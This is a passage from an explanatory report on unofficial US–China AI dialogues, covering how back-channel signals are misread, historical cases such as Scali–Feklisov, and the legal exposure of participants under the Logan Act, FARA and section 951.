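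Different channels can also convey conflicting views at the same time. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collected views that Chinese experts published within four days around the May 2026 summit in Beijing. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a sweeping cooperation framework unrealistic and favored narrow projects, such as technical exchanges on testing. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wanted to extend the US–China understanding on nuclear weapons to Britain, France and Russia and take it to the United Nations. CICIR, the think tank affiliated with the MSS, argued that only China and the United States could lead the world toward effective rules. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warned against a closed club of technological powers. An American who read all four would learn a lot about the Chinese debate, but one who had met with only one of the four might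 mistake that view for China's position.

Misunderstanding is also likely when one side speaks under instruction and the other speaks freely. Chinese participants usually stay close to official talking points, while Americans argue with each other and criticize their own government. Each side may assume the other works the same way it does, so a Chinese listener may look for a planned message in an American's stray remark, and an American may mistake coordinated remarks for independent ones.

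When some unofficial visitors sound hopeful and others sound hostile, a government's officials can quote whichever ones support their own position for or against an agreement. More channels give them more messages to choose from, so extra contact can make both supporters and opponents more confident without making them better informed.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose American officials want to know whether China is ready for a deal on testing AI systems. Before hearing from anyone, they think there is a 20% chance that it is. All numbers in this example are invented.

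An unofficial Chinese speaker then tells them that it is. Such a speaker would say so with probability 0.8 if China were ready, and with probability 0.5 if it were not, because a private scholar may be hopeful, polite or badly informed. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.16 / 0.56 ≈ 29%

In 100 such situations, China would be ready in 20, and the speaker would say so in 16 of them. China would not be ready in the other 80, but the speaker would say it was in 40 of them. So the speaker would be right in 16 of the 56 cases in which they said China was ready.

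An authorized envoy would deserve much more trust. Suppose the envoy had a 90% chance of announcing that China was ready if that were true, but only a 5% chance if it were false, because a government that makes false offers loses credibility. The announcement would then be right in 18 cases out of 22, or about 82%. Almost all of the difference comes from how rarely the envoy would make the announcement when it was false.

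Officials who mistake the scholar for an envoy will therefore put the chance of a deal at 82% when they should put it at 29%. If they would make a concession only when a deal seemed more likely than not, this mistake alone would lead them to make it.

Suppose a second unofficial speaker, as reliable as the first and with an independent opinion, says that China is not ready. This speaker would say so with probability 0.2 if China were ready and 0.5 if it were not. The chance of a deal falls to about 14%, which is lower than before either of them spoke. The pessimistic message outweighs the optimistic one because speakers of this kind lean toward optimism, so a pessimistic remark from one of them is more informative.

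| What the officials take into account | Chance that China is ready |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% |
| One unofficial "yes" | 29% |
| One "yes" from an authorized envoy | 82% |
| An unofficial "yes" and an unofficial "no" | 14% |
| The same two messages, with the first speaker mistaken for an envoy | 64% |
| Only the unofficial "no" | 9% |

Officials who misjudged the first speaker still think a deal is more likely than not, even after the second speaker contradicts the first. Selective listening also leads people who heard the same two speakers to different estimates. An optimist who counts only the "yes" puts the chance of a deal at 29%, and a skeptic who counts only the "no" puts it at 9%.

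By the same arithmetic, if five unofficial speakers said "yes" independently, the chance of a deal would rise to about 72%, but if all five were repeating one instruction, they would count as one speaker and the chance would stay at 29%.

Real officials don't have these numbers. They most need to know how often a speaker would make the same claim if it were false, but that is also the hardest number to estimate for someone they have met twice.

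### Scali and Feklisov in the Cuban missile crisis

On October 26, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, ABC television correspondent John Scali had lunch in Washington with Aleksandr Feklisov, who used the name Fomin. Feklisov was officially a Soviet diplomat but actually headed the KGB's station in the city.

Scali told the State Department that Feklisov had suggested a settlement. Under it, the Soviet Union would remove the missiles under United Nations inspection, Cuba would promise not to accept such weapons again, and the United States would promise not to invade Cuba. That evening, Scali gave Feklisov an encouraging reply from Secretary of State Dean Rusk. A letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, arrived the same night and hinted at a similar bargain. President Kennedy's advisers read the two together and took Scali's report as a clearer version of Khrushchev's offer.

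The Kremlin probably had not authorized Feklisov to propose anything. *Using KGB Documents* (1995), by the historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, found no evidence in Soviet intelligence records that it had. Feklisov reported to Moscow that Scali had suggested the terms, and his report arrived too late to influence Khrushchev's letter. Each man seems to have believed that the other was speaking for his government.

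The next day Khrushchev publicly added a demand that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. Scali accused Feklisov of "a stinking double cross". But Moscow had not broken its word if Feklisov never made an official offer.

The mistake seems to have done little harm. The crisis ended through a different channel, after the president's brother Robert Kennedy met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, on the evening of October 27 and privately assured him that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey. The misunderstanding may even have helped, by persuading American officials that a peaceful settlement was within reach. This was partly luck, because the terms Scali reported were close to ones Khrushchev would accept. If they had been far more generous to the United States, the president might have held out for something Moscow had never offered.

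### The 2023 talks about Ukraine

In April 2023, more than a year after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, three former US officials met the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, in New York. They were Richard Haass, then president of the Council on Foreign Relations, and the scholars Charles Kupchan and Thomas Graham. NBC News revealed the meeting that July in *Former U.S. officials have held secret Ukraine talks with prominent Russians*. According to its unnamed sources, the group discussed possible terms for ending the war, including the fate of territory that Ukraine might never recover. The Biden administration knew of the meeting but had not directed it, and the participants briefed the National Security Council afterwards.

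Unlike Lavrov, the Americans could not speak for their government. Earlier that month, two of them, Haass and Kupchan, had argued in *The West Needs a New Strategy in Ukraine* (*Foreign Affairs*) that the West should strengthen Ukraine for its coming offensive and then press for a ceasefire. The administration said publicly that it would decide nothing about Ukraine without Ukraine. So Lavrov had to judge whether he was hearing three private opinions or an early version of what Washington would later accept.

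In a July interview with *The Moscow Times*, a former official involved in unofficial contacts with Moscow said the American side had made clear that the United States was ready to work constructively with Russia's security concerns, though a private citizen cannot promise that. The National Security Council denied asking anyone to open a back channel or passing messages through one. A suspicious Russian official could discount the denial, since a government using a back channel would probably deny it too.

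Critics objected most strongly to the absence of Ukrainians. Michael McFaul, a former US ambassador to Russia, argued that unofficial talks about ending the war had to include them. Others feared that the meeting would make Washington look eager to settle and so encourage Russia to wait for better terms. Defenders replied that the former officials had no power to concede anything, had kept the White House informed and could learn things diplomats could not while official relations were so poor. The former official told *The Moscow Times* that the Russians had struggled to explain what they wanted, which would be useful to know.

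None of the participants faced charges under the Logan Act, a US law against some private diplomacy. There is no public evidence that Russia changed its terms because of the talks. Lavrov could have misunderstood the meeting, but nobody has shown that he did.

### American companies ask for a slowdown

Within two days in September 2026, Chinese officials heard opposite messages about AI from American companies and the American president. The companies' message had been building for some time. Fortune (2026) reported that in July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that by early September AI executives increasingly believed they were in a race they could not safely slow on their own.

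On September 12 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging companies and governments to slow the improvement of AI systems. Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI said they shared his concerns. The next day Trump told reporters that the warnings were exaggerated and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, said a moratorium would let China get ahead. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, told Altman and Amodei to "go ahead" and slow down, but to stop pretending they needed anyone's permission.

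Although the appeal was a series of public statements rather than a Track 2 dialogue, it posed the same problem for a foreign listener. The people asking for a slowdown ran the companies that would have to slow down, but they could not commit the US government, which had spent the summer promoting the opposite. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that a White House adviser stressed adoption and economic growth at a United Nations meeting on AI governance in July.

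Amodei's essay also contained two messages that were hard to reconcile. He wrote that slowing AI worldwide would require cooperation with China, but he also wanted the United States to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation would look like on those terms, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that chip restrictions were still in dispute when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two months later.

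China's reply was ambiguous too. On September 14 Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. In the words that both Xinhua and ABC News quoted, he did not mention a slowdown. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) presented the remark as a response to the call for a slowdown and did not mention Amodei's wish to restrict China, while ABC News presented it as a response to that wish. Readers could conclude from Xinhua that Beijing had rejected a slowdown, and from ABC News that it had rejected only containment.

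Chinese state media were more openly hostile. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) concluded that the companies wanted to protect their dominance of the market. It noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had signed enormous contracts for computing power, and that OpenAI had released a new model in early September. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, told the newspaper that the leading companies were trying to turn a temporary lead into lasting barriers for others. Just after accusing Amodei of serving American dominance, the newspaper approvingly quoted doubts about the companies' motives from David Sacks, an adviser to the American president.

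None of these Chinese critics mistook the appeal for American policy. They thought the companies would have called for a slowdown whether or not the United States was ready for one. In the invented example, a message that is equally likely in both cases leaves the probability at 20%. The critics may have been too dismissive, since more than 1,200 employees had signed the July statement and many of them had little to gain from new barriers to competition. But the companies' behavior and the president's remarks were both real evidence for the critics' view.

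Less than two weeks after Trump rejected a slowdown, he and Xi agreed on a continuing official dialogue and an incident channel, so treating his rejection as a refusal to discuss safety would also have been a mistake.

### An association with an unclear status

American listeners face a similar puzzle with the China AI Safety and Development Association. Its leaders describe it as China's counterpart to the government-backed AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents for *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, and concluded that the association's governmental status was deliberately ambiguous.

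Before the association appeared, foreigners could not be sure which organization to talk to. During 2024 several groups seemed to be competing to become China's institute. New institutions opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared purporting to represent a Chinese institute. Zeng Yi, who later spoke at the Sanders forum, announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024. In September he showed a slide at the United Nations about a similar body with a different name.

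The association finally launched in February 2025 at an event alongside the Paris AI summit. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, wrote that it had government support, but Singer and colleagues could not establish which part of the government supported it. They thought it might be the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning body. By June 2025 the association seemed to have no staff or budget of its own, and its listed address and phone number were at Tsinghua University. Fu appeared closely connected to it, but its website did not mention her.

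Even the name differs between audiences. The English name puts "safety" before "development", and the Chinese name reverses the order. The English name has ended in either "association" or "network", while the Chinese name has always used the word for "network". Singer and colleagues suggested that the leaders might be stressing safety abroad and development at home. The website seemed to exist only in English.

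The arrangement helps China because experts can represent the country abroad while keeping their university posts, and the Communist Party avoids choosing one institution over its rivals. But a foreign listener may overestimate what the association can promise. A document it presented in Paris called for early-warning thresholds for AI systems that might cause a catastrophe. A British official could easily infer that China would apply such thresholds to its own companies, but Singer and colleagues found few signs that the association had any role in domestic regulation.

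Dismissing the association as a facade would also be a mistake. Its experts include Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, who have advised or influenced the government for years. In April 2025, the Party's Politburo held a study session that warned of "unprecedented risks" from AI. Singer and colleagues thought the association's experts might be influencing China's leaders but could not show it.

Government officials can also send misleading signals. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the people who best understand advanced AI systems often cannot make decisions about them. The American example is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests advanced models but has no power over their release. In April 2026 the White House removed the center's new director after four days because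 he had worked for Anthropic. An engineer from the center would be both an American official and an expert, but could still be wrong about what Washington would accept.

### Joint statements that neither government adopted

A joint statement by American and Chinese experts can look like an agreement between their countries. At the first IDAIS meeting, in Oxford in October 2023, participants called for coordinated global action on AI safety. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval. Neither government has adopted these red lines as binding policy.

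The signatures may suggest government backing. Yao, one of the main conveners, has received a public letter of praise from Xi, and Xue signed two of the first three statements while advising the government. A Western reader may reasonably infer that Beijing did not object to the text, but not that Beijing agreed with it. A Chinese reader can infer even less about Washington from the signatures of Hinton and Bengio, who work in Canada.

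Governments sometimes express similar concerns without adopting the proposals. A few days after the Oxford meeting, the United States and China signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. The declaration acknowledged that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". British officials had planned the summit well before the scientists met, so the timing does not show that the scientists influenced it. But the timing could lead a reader to confuse the declaration with the scientists' later statement. The declaration recognized a danger, while the statement proposed limits that would have constrained companies in both countries.

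### When ambiguity is useful

Defenders of unofficial talks can reply that governments often want the ambiguity. An official who proposes a compromise openly may look weak at home, and the other side may accept the concession and ask for more. If a retired official suggests the same idea, the government can see how the rival reacts and then disown the idea. The Biden administration tested its ideas for resuming military talks with China this way. Barring unofficial participants from hinting at their government's views would remove one of the main reasons for holding the talks.

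This reply is strong, but it depends on whether the recipient knows the messenger's authority. Robert Kennedy's assurance about the missiles in Turkey was secret, and the administration could have denied it in public. But Dobrynin knew that he was speaking to the president's brother and closest adviser, so the message was clear to him. Scali's message was also deniable, but neither he nor Feklisov understood the other's authority.

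Floating an idea works best when the listener treats it as a question. In the invented example, one unofficial "yes" raises the probability of a deal from 20% to 29%, which may justify a cautious official inquiry but not a concession. That inquiry needs an official channel. Formal negotiations followed the military talks, so the Chinese side could see which ideas Washington really supported. Without an official channel, a hint may circulate for months with nobody able to confirm or deny it.

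The idea should also be specific enough to test. Officials can clearly answer "Would Beijing accept a hotline between these two offices?", but almost nothing Beijing does later could disprove "China is open to cooperation." The government must be able to disown the idea without damaging the person who conveyed it, or experienced participants will stop volunteering.

Ambiguity is much more dangerous in a crisis. If an AI system appeared to attack a power grid and the other government denied responsibility, officials might have only hours to decide whether to believe the denial. A private scientist's reassurance would be better than silence, but officials could not wait for the next dialogue to find out who had authorized it. The Straits Times reported that Bessent wanted the official dialogue and its incident channel to help the two countries avoid misunderstandings.

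Official talks also make it easier to check what people say in unofficial ones. If a Chinese scholar hints that Beijing would share its testing methods, an American participant can report the remark and Bessent's team can ask its Chinese counterparts. But Asia Society, which hosts a Track 1.5 dialogue with China, warned that Bessent's small staff would struggle to coordinate all the agencies that want a role. The team may therefore lack the time to check such hints, which would leave them ambiguous.

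## What the Logan Act forbids and whether it reaches AI dialogues

Congress passed the Logan Act in 1799 to restrict private diplomacy. The act could in principle apply to an American who discusses AI policy with a Chinese official. No criminal trial has tested its meaning, so the fullest official guide is the Justice Department's *The Logan Act* (2020), a legal opinion for the attorney general. The opinion shows how prosecutors would probably read the act, but it does not bind judges.

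### What a prosecutor would have to prove

The act is section 953 of Title 18 of the US Code and was still in force in April 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Private Correspondence with Foreign Governments* (2026). The offense has four elements, and a prosecutor must prove all of them:

- Citizenship: The accused is a US citizen, living anywhere in the world.
- No authority: The accused acted "without authority of the United States".
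- Contact: The accused directly or indirectly began or carried on "any correspondence or intercourse" with a foreign government, or with one of its officers or agents.
- Intent: The accused meant either to influence a foreign government in a dispute with the United States, or "to defeat the measures of the United States".

The maximum penalty under the Logan Act is three years in prison, a fine, or both. Congress removed the act's $5,000 limit on fines in 1994, so the general federal limit of $250,000 for a felony now applies. The act exempts citizens who seek redress from a foreign government for an injury they have suffered. For example, an American could ask the Chinese government to return a laptop that police had seized from them.

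Many AI researchers in the United States are foreign nationals, whom the act does not cover directly. They could still be guilty as accomplices if they helped a citizen break it.

In the Justice Department's view, only the executive branch can give authority, but it can do so informally. An official can tell someone to go ahead, or imply permission by inviting that person to join an official mission. In June 1961, when private Americans were negotiating with Cuba to free prisoners from the Bay of Pigs invasion, a department lawyer thought the talks might be "of doubtful legality" if President Kennedy had not indicated he had no objection.

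Contact means an exchange or an attempt to start one, so a private letter to a foreign minister can count even if the minister never answers. A newspaper article does not count, and an open letter usually does not, because the writer is addressing the public.

The intent element depends on what the two governments are doing. The department reads "disputes or controversies" to include anything under official negotiation, even friendly negotiation, but not every subject of public debate. Someone who interferes to help the American negotiators is as guilty as someone who interferes to hinder them. "Measures" must be concrete policies or actions.

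On this reading, official AI talks have made the act more relevant to unofficial ones. Before May 2026 the American and Chinese governments were barely discussing AI risk, so a private citizen had little negotiation to interfere with. Now that the governments are negotiating over AI incidents, an American who presses a Chinese official on that subject comes closer to breaking the law.

### George Logan and the two indictments

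In 1798 the United States and France were close to full-scale war. George Logan, a Quaker doctor from Philadelphia, sailed to France on his own initiative to make peace. He carried a letter of introduction from Thomas Jefferson, the vice president and President John Adams's main political opponent. French leaders, who already wanted to calm the conflict, received Logan warmly, lifted an embargo on American merchant ships and freed American sailors.

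Logan said he had claimed no public authority and had wanted only to prevent a war. Adams and his allies thought Logan had undercut the official envoys by suggesting to the French that they could wait for the 1800 election and negotiate with a friendlier party. Adams signed the act on January 30, 1799.

Prosecutors have obtained two known indictments under the Logan Act. In 1803 a grand jury indicted Francis Flournoy, a Kentucky farmer, for a newspaper article that favored a separate western nation allied with France. He apparently fled, and the case went no further. The Justice Department now thinks he did not break the act, because he wrote for the public.

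The second case arose from a private letter that Jonas Levy sent in 1851 to Mexico's president, Mariano Arista, urging him to reject a treaty with the United States about a railway across southern Mexico. Levy had his own plans for the route. A grand jury indicted him in 1852, but prosecutors dropped the case after Arista refused to hand over the letter. The Congressional Research Service's 2018 briefing *The Logan Act* dates the case to 1853.

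A technical expert's position is closer to that of several prominent American lawyers who wrote opinions on a legal question about captured ships. Spain relied on those opinions when it refused to compensate American citizens. James Madison, then secretary of state, believed the lawyers had broken the act, and a Senate committee agreed in 1803, but the administration did not prosecute them.

No court had convicted anyone under the act by December 2020, when the Justice Department reviewed this history. A military court had convicted an airman in 1950 on a charge modeled on the act, but he had also tried to pass classified information to the Soviet Union.

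### Accusations, passports and the 1975 reading

Politicians have invoked the act far more than prosecutors have. President Reagan suggested that Jesse Jackson had broken it by traveling to Syria, Cuba and Nicaragua in 1984, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Conducting Foreign Relations Without Authority* (2015). In 2015 critics accused 47 senators of breaking it by writing to Iran's leaders during nuclear negotiations. Neither case appears to have led to an official penalty.

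In 1976, Senator Barry Goldwater accused former President Nixon of breaking the Logan Act over his visit to China as a private citizen that year. The State Department replied to a similar inquiry that it knew of no reason to think Nixon had the intent the act forbids.

The State Department has sometimes enforced the act by restricting travel. In 1917 it refused passports to Americans who wanted to attend a socialist peace conference in Stockholm, where some delegates semi-officially represented enemy governments. But it said it would not invoke the act against unofficial conferences that discussed "peace in the abstract" and did not try to interfere in the final terms. That distinction favors Track 2 meetings, though it was one department's wartime policy and does not bind prosecutors today.

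The State Department gave its best-known interpretation of the act in 1975, after Senators John Sparkman and George McGovern had met Cuban officials. It said that the act was clearly meant to stop unauthorized people from intervening in disputes between governments, and that nothing in it seemed to prevent members of Congress from talking to foreign officials as part of their legislative duties. The department had known the purpose of the senators' trip and approved their passports for it, and McGovern had told the Cubans that he had "come to listen and learn".

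The Justice Department reads the 1975 statement narrowly. It accepts that legislators may gather information abroad but says they need the executive's permission to negotiate. A scientist cannot rely on legislative duties, so the useful part of the precedent is McGovern's assurance that he was only listening.

### Why one country might need one voice

A foreign government that hears several American positions can hold out for the one it likes best. Suppose Bessent asks China to report serious AI incidents within a day, and a former official privately tells Beijing that the next administration would accept a week. China then has a reason to delay agreeing, even if the former official said this was a guess.

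Representative Nathaniel Smith made a related argument in the 1799 debate. He said that a treaty negotiated by a private citizen would not bind the government, but that the government would have to "sit down and form an opinion on" it. Private negotiators could therefore decide what the president had to deal with. The Supreme Court has also recognized the president's unique role in communicating with foreign governments.

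This is a good argument against private bargaining but a much weaker one against discussion among scientists, who may disagree about a test without offering anyone a deal. It also doesn't show that prison is necessary, since a president can correct a false impression by telling the other government what American policy is. But the correction may come too late in a crisis, or the other government may not believe it.

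### Would the act survive in court?

A criminal law must be clear enough for ordinary people to know what it forbids. In *Waldron v. British Petroleum* (1964), a business dispute over Iranian oil, a federal judge wrote that the Logan Act's vague terms "defeat" and "measures" raised doubts about whether it was constitutional. The judge decided the matter on other grounds and invited Congress to consider more precise wording.

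The Justice Department replied that other criminal laws use the same words, and that the intent requirement protects people from breaking the act by accident. That requirement protects someone who makes a careless remark about chip policy, but it does less for typical Track 2 participants, who often hope to influence both governments and must still guess which subjects count as disputes.

The act also punishes people for what they say, so under the First Amendment the government would probably have to show that the act is necessary to serve a compelling interest. The department relied on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on helping designated terrorist groups, even when the help was training in peaceful methods. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the government had made detailed findings about terrorism to support that ban.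 The Logan Act has no such findings and seems to restrict more kinds of speech.

Long disuse is a weaker objection, because only Congress can repeal a law, and it stays in force even if prosecutors ignore it. The judge in *Waldron* rejected the objection with a line from Shakespeare: "The law hath not been dead, though it hath slept."

The Justice Department concluded in 2020 that the act was constitutional. The department has an interest in that answer, because the act protects the power of its own branch, the executive. In 1978 one of its task forces had supported repeal and called the act "quite possibly unconstitutional", though without a full analysis. The 2020 opinion also addressed only whether the whole act was invalid. A scientist on trial could still argue that applying it to a particular conversation violated the First Amendment.

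### Does a Chinese professor count as an agent?

Neither the act nor the Justice Department's opinion defines "agent". In ordinary legal usage, an agent acts on someone else's behalf and under that person's control. A job at a state university does not meet this test, just as a physicist at the University of California does not speak for California. A Tsinghua professor who describes her own research is probably not an agent, but she probably is one, at least for that meeting, if a ministry has told her what to propose and asked her to bring back an answer.

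Members of state advisory committees are harder to classify. Xue Lan, who spoke at the Sanders forum, chairs an expert committee under China's science ministry. Advising a ministry does not normally give someone the power to act for it, so a court would probably ask whether he had come on the committee's behalf. A prosecutor could argue more strongly from his post as a counsellor to the State Council, since a court might consider a counsellor an "officer" of the government.

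The word "indirectly" may make a counterpart's official status less important. An American who asks a professor to take a message to a minister is trying to reach the government, whatever the professor's status. Merely suspecting that the professor will report the conversation falls well short of that. The difference would be hard to prove, especially since Americans at these meetings often know that their counterparts have contacts in Beijing and value them for it.

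At Track 1.5 meetings, Americans may clearly be in contact with a foreign government. Representatives of Chinese government agencies attended the August 2026 dialogue in Beijing, for example, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026). But talking to them is legal without the intent that the Logan Act forbids.

### Four AI situations

Scientists who compare methods for evaluating AI systems face little risk under the Logan Act. Suppose an American explains to an audience that includes a Chinese official how she tests whether a model can help with a cyberattack. She is not asking China to do anything or opposing an American policy, so she lacks the intent the act requires. The risk rises if she urges the official to accept a particular testing rule that the two governments are negotiating. She might still be at risk even if Washington wanted the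 same rule.

A joint public statement is also unlikely to violate the act, but its contents can closely relate to current disputes between governments. In October 2025, American and Chinese experts met in Beijing and issued the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). They recommended replacing broad restrictions on advanced chips with permits for uses that did not affect national security. They also wanted a process for removing companies from control lists and a promise by both countries not to launch cyberattacks on each other's AI data centers. Trump and Xi met in South Korea the same week to negotiate on trade and technology.

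The published text resembles an open letter, which the act does not normally cover. But the experts drafted it together in private, and several of the Chinese delegates worked at state universities, so a prosecutor could argue that the drafting was an indirect exchange with the Chinese government, though proving intent would be difficult. Americans who ask the US government to loosen its chip controls are lobbying their own government, which is legal. The act would apply only if they were also trying to get the Chinese government to obstruct American policy or change its position in the negotiations.

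The act most clearly covers an American who privately urges a Chinese official to reject an American proposal. Suppose an AI safety advocate thinks Bessent's plan for reporting incidents is too weak and, at a dinner in Beijing, tells a foreign ministry official to refuse it and hold out for a treaty. The act covers her because she is a citizen without authority who is talking to a foreign official to influence China in a negotiation with the United States. Her wish to make AI safer is no defense, though she could legally publish the same advice in a newspaper.

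Levy did much the same when he wrote to Mexico's president, and his case shows why a conviction would be difficult even here. Prosecutors would need evidence of what she said, but the Chinese official would probably not testify, and other guests might have promised to keep the conversation confidential.

The fourth situation depends on who sent the messenger. Suppose a former American official tells a Chinese vice-minister that Washington would allow more chip exports if China let inspectors into its data centers. If the White House asked him to say this, he has authority and commits no offense. If a chip company sent him, or he thought of it himself, he is probably violating the act, because chip controls are a specific American policy that the two governments are arguing about.

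It is less clear what happens if he tells the White House beforehand and gets no reply, which might mean consent or that nobody read the email. The Americans who met Lavrov in 2023 were in a similar position, since the administration knew of their meeting but had not directed it. Kennedy, by contrast, had indicated that he did not object to the Cuban talks.

### No known case involving an AI dialogue

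No prosecutor appears to have used the Logan Act against a participant in an AI dialogue. Even the Sanders forum does not seem to have drawn a Logan Act accusation. Fox News quoted several critics of the event, including Representative Pat Harrigan, who objected to giving China "a seat at the table", but none mentioned the act. Sanders would have had a good defense, because he questioned experts in public and did not negotiate with them.

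The Trump administration has threatened to use a different law. Hampton (2026) reported in *Trump brands AI skeptics 'traitors' as his DOJ threatens prison* that the Justice Department issued a public warning on September 16 about people who act for foreign powers without registering. The warning named no one and did not mention AI.

Even without a prosecution, participants could lose their influence if officials became suspicious of them, so Guest and colleagues advised facilitators to make clear that everyone present represents only themselves. Such a disclaimer, which Logan also made, may help to show that participants were not trying to negotiate, but it does not give them the authority the act requires.

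A participant who expects to talk with Chinese officials about a current dispute can ask the State Department for permission. From 1934 to 1960 the department had formal rules for Americans who wanted to advise foreign governments on matters before the department. Since then it has given permission case by case.

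## The foreign-agent, export-control and secrecy laws that bind participants

The Logan Act has gone almost unused for two centuries, but officials regularly enforce other laws that bind participants in unofficial dialogues. American laws restrict working for a foreign government, passing on technology and revealing an employer's secrets. Chinese participants face broader secrecy laws and often need permission to attend.

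### When a participant becomes a foreign agent

The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) of 1938 requires certain people who act for a "foreign principal" to register with the Justice Department and disclose their activities and income. It covers those who act at the principal's order or request, or under its direction or control. *DOJ Tightens FARA Enforcement*, a guide by Cohen, Petersen and Burbage from the law firm Holtzman Vogel, explains that the principal can be a government, a political party, a company or a private individual. The act applies only if the agent also does at least one of four things for the principal in the United States: engage in political activities, work as a publicist or political consultant, collect or hand out money, or represent the principal before American officials.

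Someone can be a foreign agent without being paid, so the meaning of "request" matters a great deal. In 1982 a federal appeals court said a request falls somewhere between a command and a plea. If a Tsinghua professor ends a dialogue by saying she hopes Congress will hear about the group's recommendations, an American who then describes them to a senator because he agrees with them is probably not her agent. He might be if her university had asked him to arrange the meeting, written his talking points and expected a report afterwards.

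FARA exempts people who engage only in genuine religious, academic, scientific or artistic activities. Under the Justice Department's regulations, they lose this exemption if they also engage in political activities, which include trying to change American opinion on foreign policy. The exemption therefore covers two scientists who compare ways of testing AI models, but not a dialogue that aims to change policy. Such a dialogue doesn't need the exemption if nobody is acting for a foreign principal. Cohen and colleagues point out that people who claim an exemption must prove that it applies to them if there is a dispute. A willful violation of FARA can bring five years in prison.

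Section 951 of Title 18 makes it a crime to act in the United States as an agent of a foreign government without first notifying the attorney general. It is narrower than FARA in that the agent must have agreed to work under the direction or control of a foreign government or official, so a request alone is not enough. But it covers every kind of activity, has no academic exemption and carries up to ten years in prison. Dickson Yeo, who recruited Americans for Chinese intelligence, pleaded guilty under this law. A participant who agreed with a Chinese ministry to collect experts' views on chip controls in Washington could also break it, even if none of those views were secret.

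The recent case closest to Track 2 involved South Korea, an American ally. In July 2024 prosecutors charged Sue Mi Terry, a former CIA analyst who worked at the Council on Foreign Relations, under FARA. The US Department of Justice's *Former CIA and White House Official Sue Mi Terry Arrested* alleged that South Korean intelligence officers had given her two designer handbags, a coat and expensive meals, and had put about $37,000 into an account she controlled at her think tank. Prosecutors also alleged that South Korean officials had paid her to write articles using positions and phrases they supplied.

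Terry denied the charges, and prosecutors later deferred the case, according to FARA.us, a website that follows the act. Prosecutors who defer a case normally drop the charges if the defendant meets certain conditions, so no jury decided whether she had been an agent. The alleged gifts and dictated phrases go well beyond an ordinary dialogue, but writing newspaper articles after talking to foreign officials is normal work for policy researchers. Rottman's *New FARA prosecution sweeps in op-ed writing*, written for the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, drew attention to that part of the case.

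Prosecutors have also used FARA against campaigners who opposed a dangerous technology. The Peace Information Center had sought American support for a ban on nuclear weapons. In 1951 a grand jury indicted the center and five of its officers, including its chairman, the scholar W.E.B. Du Bois, for failing to register. A judge acquitted them that November because prosecutors had not shown that the defendants were working for a foreign principal.

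### Changes in enforcement since 2025

Prosecutors brought only seven criminal cases under FARA in the 50 years to 2016, according to *Deputy Assistant Attorney General National Security Division Adam Hickey Delivers Remarks*. The Justice Department's inspector general criticized this record in 2016, and prosecutors have since brought several dozen criminal charges, according to Covington's *FARA A Guide for the Perplexed* (2026).

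The Trump administration has sent mixed signals about who is at risk under FARA. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi limited criminal FARA charges to conduct resembling traditional espionage, which seemed to lower the risk for researchers. In September 2025, according to FARA.us' *FARA Enforcement Update 2025*, the president ordered agencies to investigate FARA violations by, among others, "non-governmental organizations and American citizens" with close ties to foreign governments or "influence networks". The order mainly concerned domestic political violence, but its description of whom to investigate could still fit an American nonprofit that meets regularly with a Chinese state university. Prosecutors could charge the nonprofit only if it had violated FARA.

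The best-known cases since then have involved covert work. In May 2026 a jury convicted the former congressman David Rivera over a secret lobbying campaign for Venezuela. Eileen Wang, a former mayor of Arcadia, California, agreed to plead guilty under section 951 to acting at the direction of Chinese officials. The US Department of Justice's *Russian National Indicted for Acting as a Foreign Agent of Russia* (2026) announced charges in November against Igor D'iu, whom prosecutors accuse of spying on a Silicon Valley technology and defense company. None of these cases involved an unofficial dialogue.

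The Justice Department's public warning of September 16, 2026 covered both FARA and section 951. It mentioned "false affiliations" and "covert funding", which critics of the dialogues also fear. The law firm Wiley observed in an alert, *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents* (2026), that enforcement had been fairly quiet for a year and suggested that the warning might signal an increase.

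The department is also revising its FARA regulations. In August 2026 it was considering a final rule that would expand the exemptions companies and law firms commonly use, according to Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward With Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026). But the law firm Morrison Foerster concluded in *New Advisory Opinions Expand FARA's Reach* that the department's recent advisory opinions continued to narrow key exemptions. An organizer who is unsure whether to register can request an advisory opinion, and the department has published 199 of them.

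### When a conversation counts as an export

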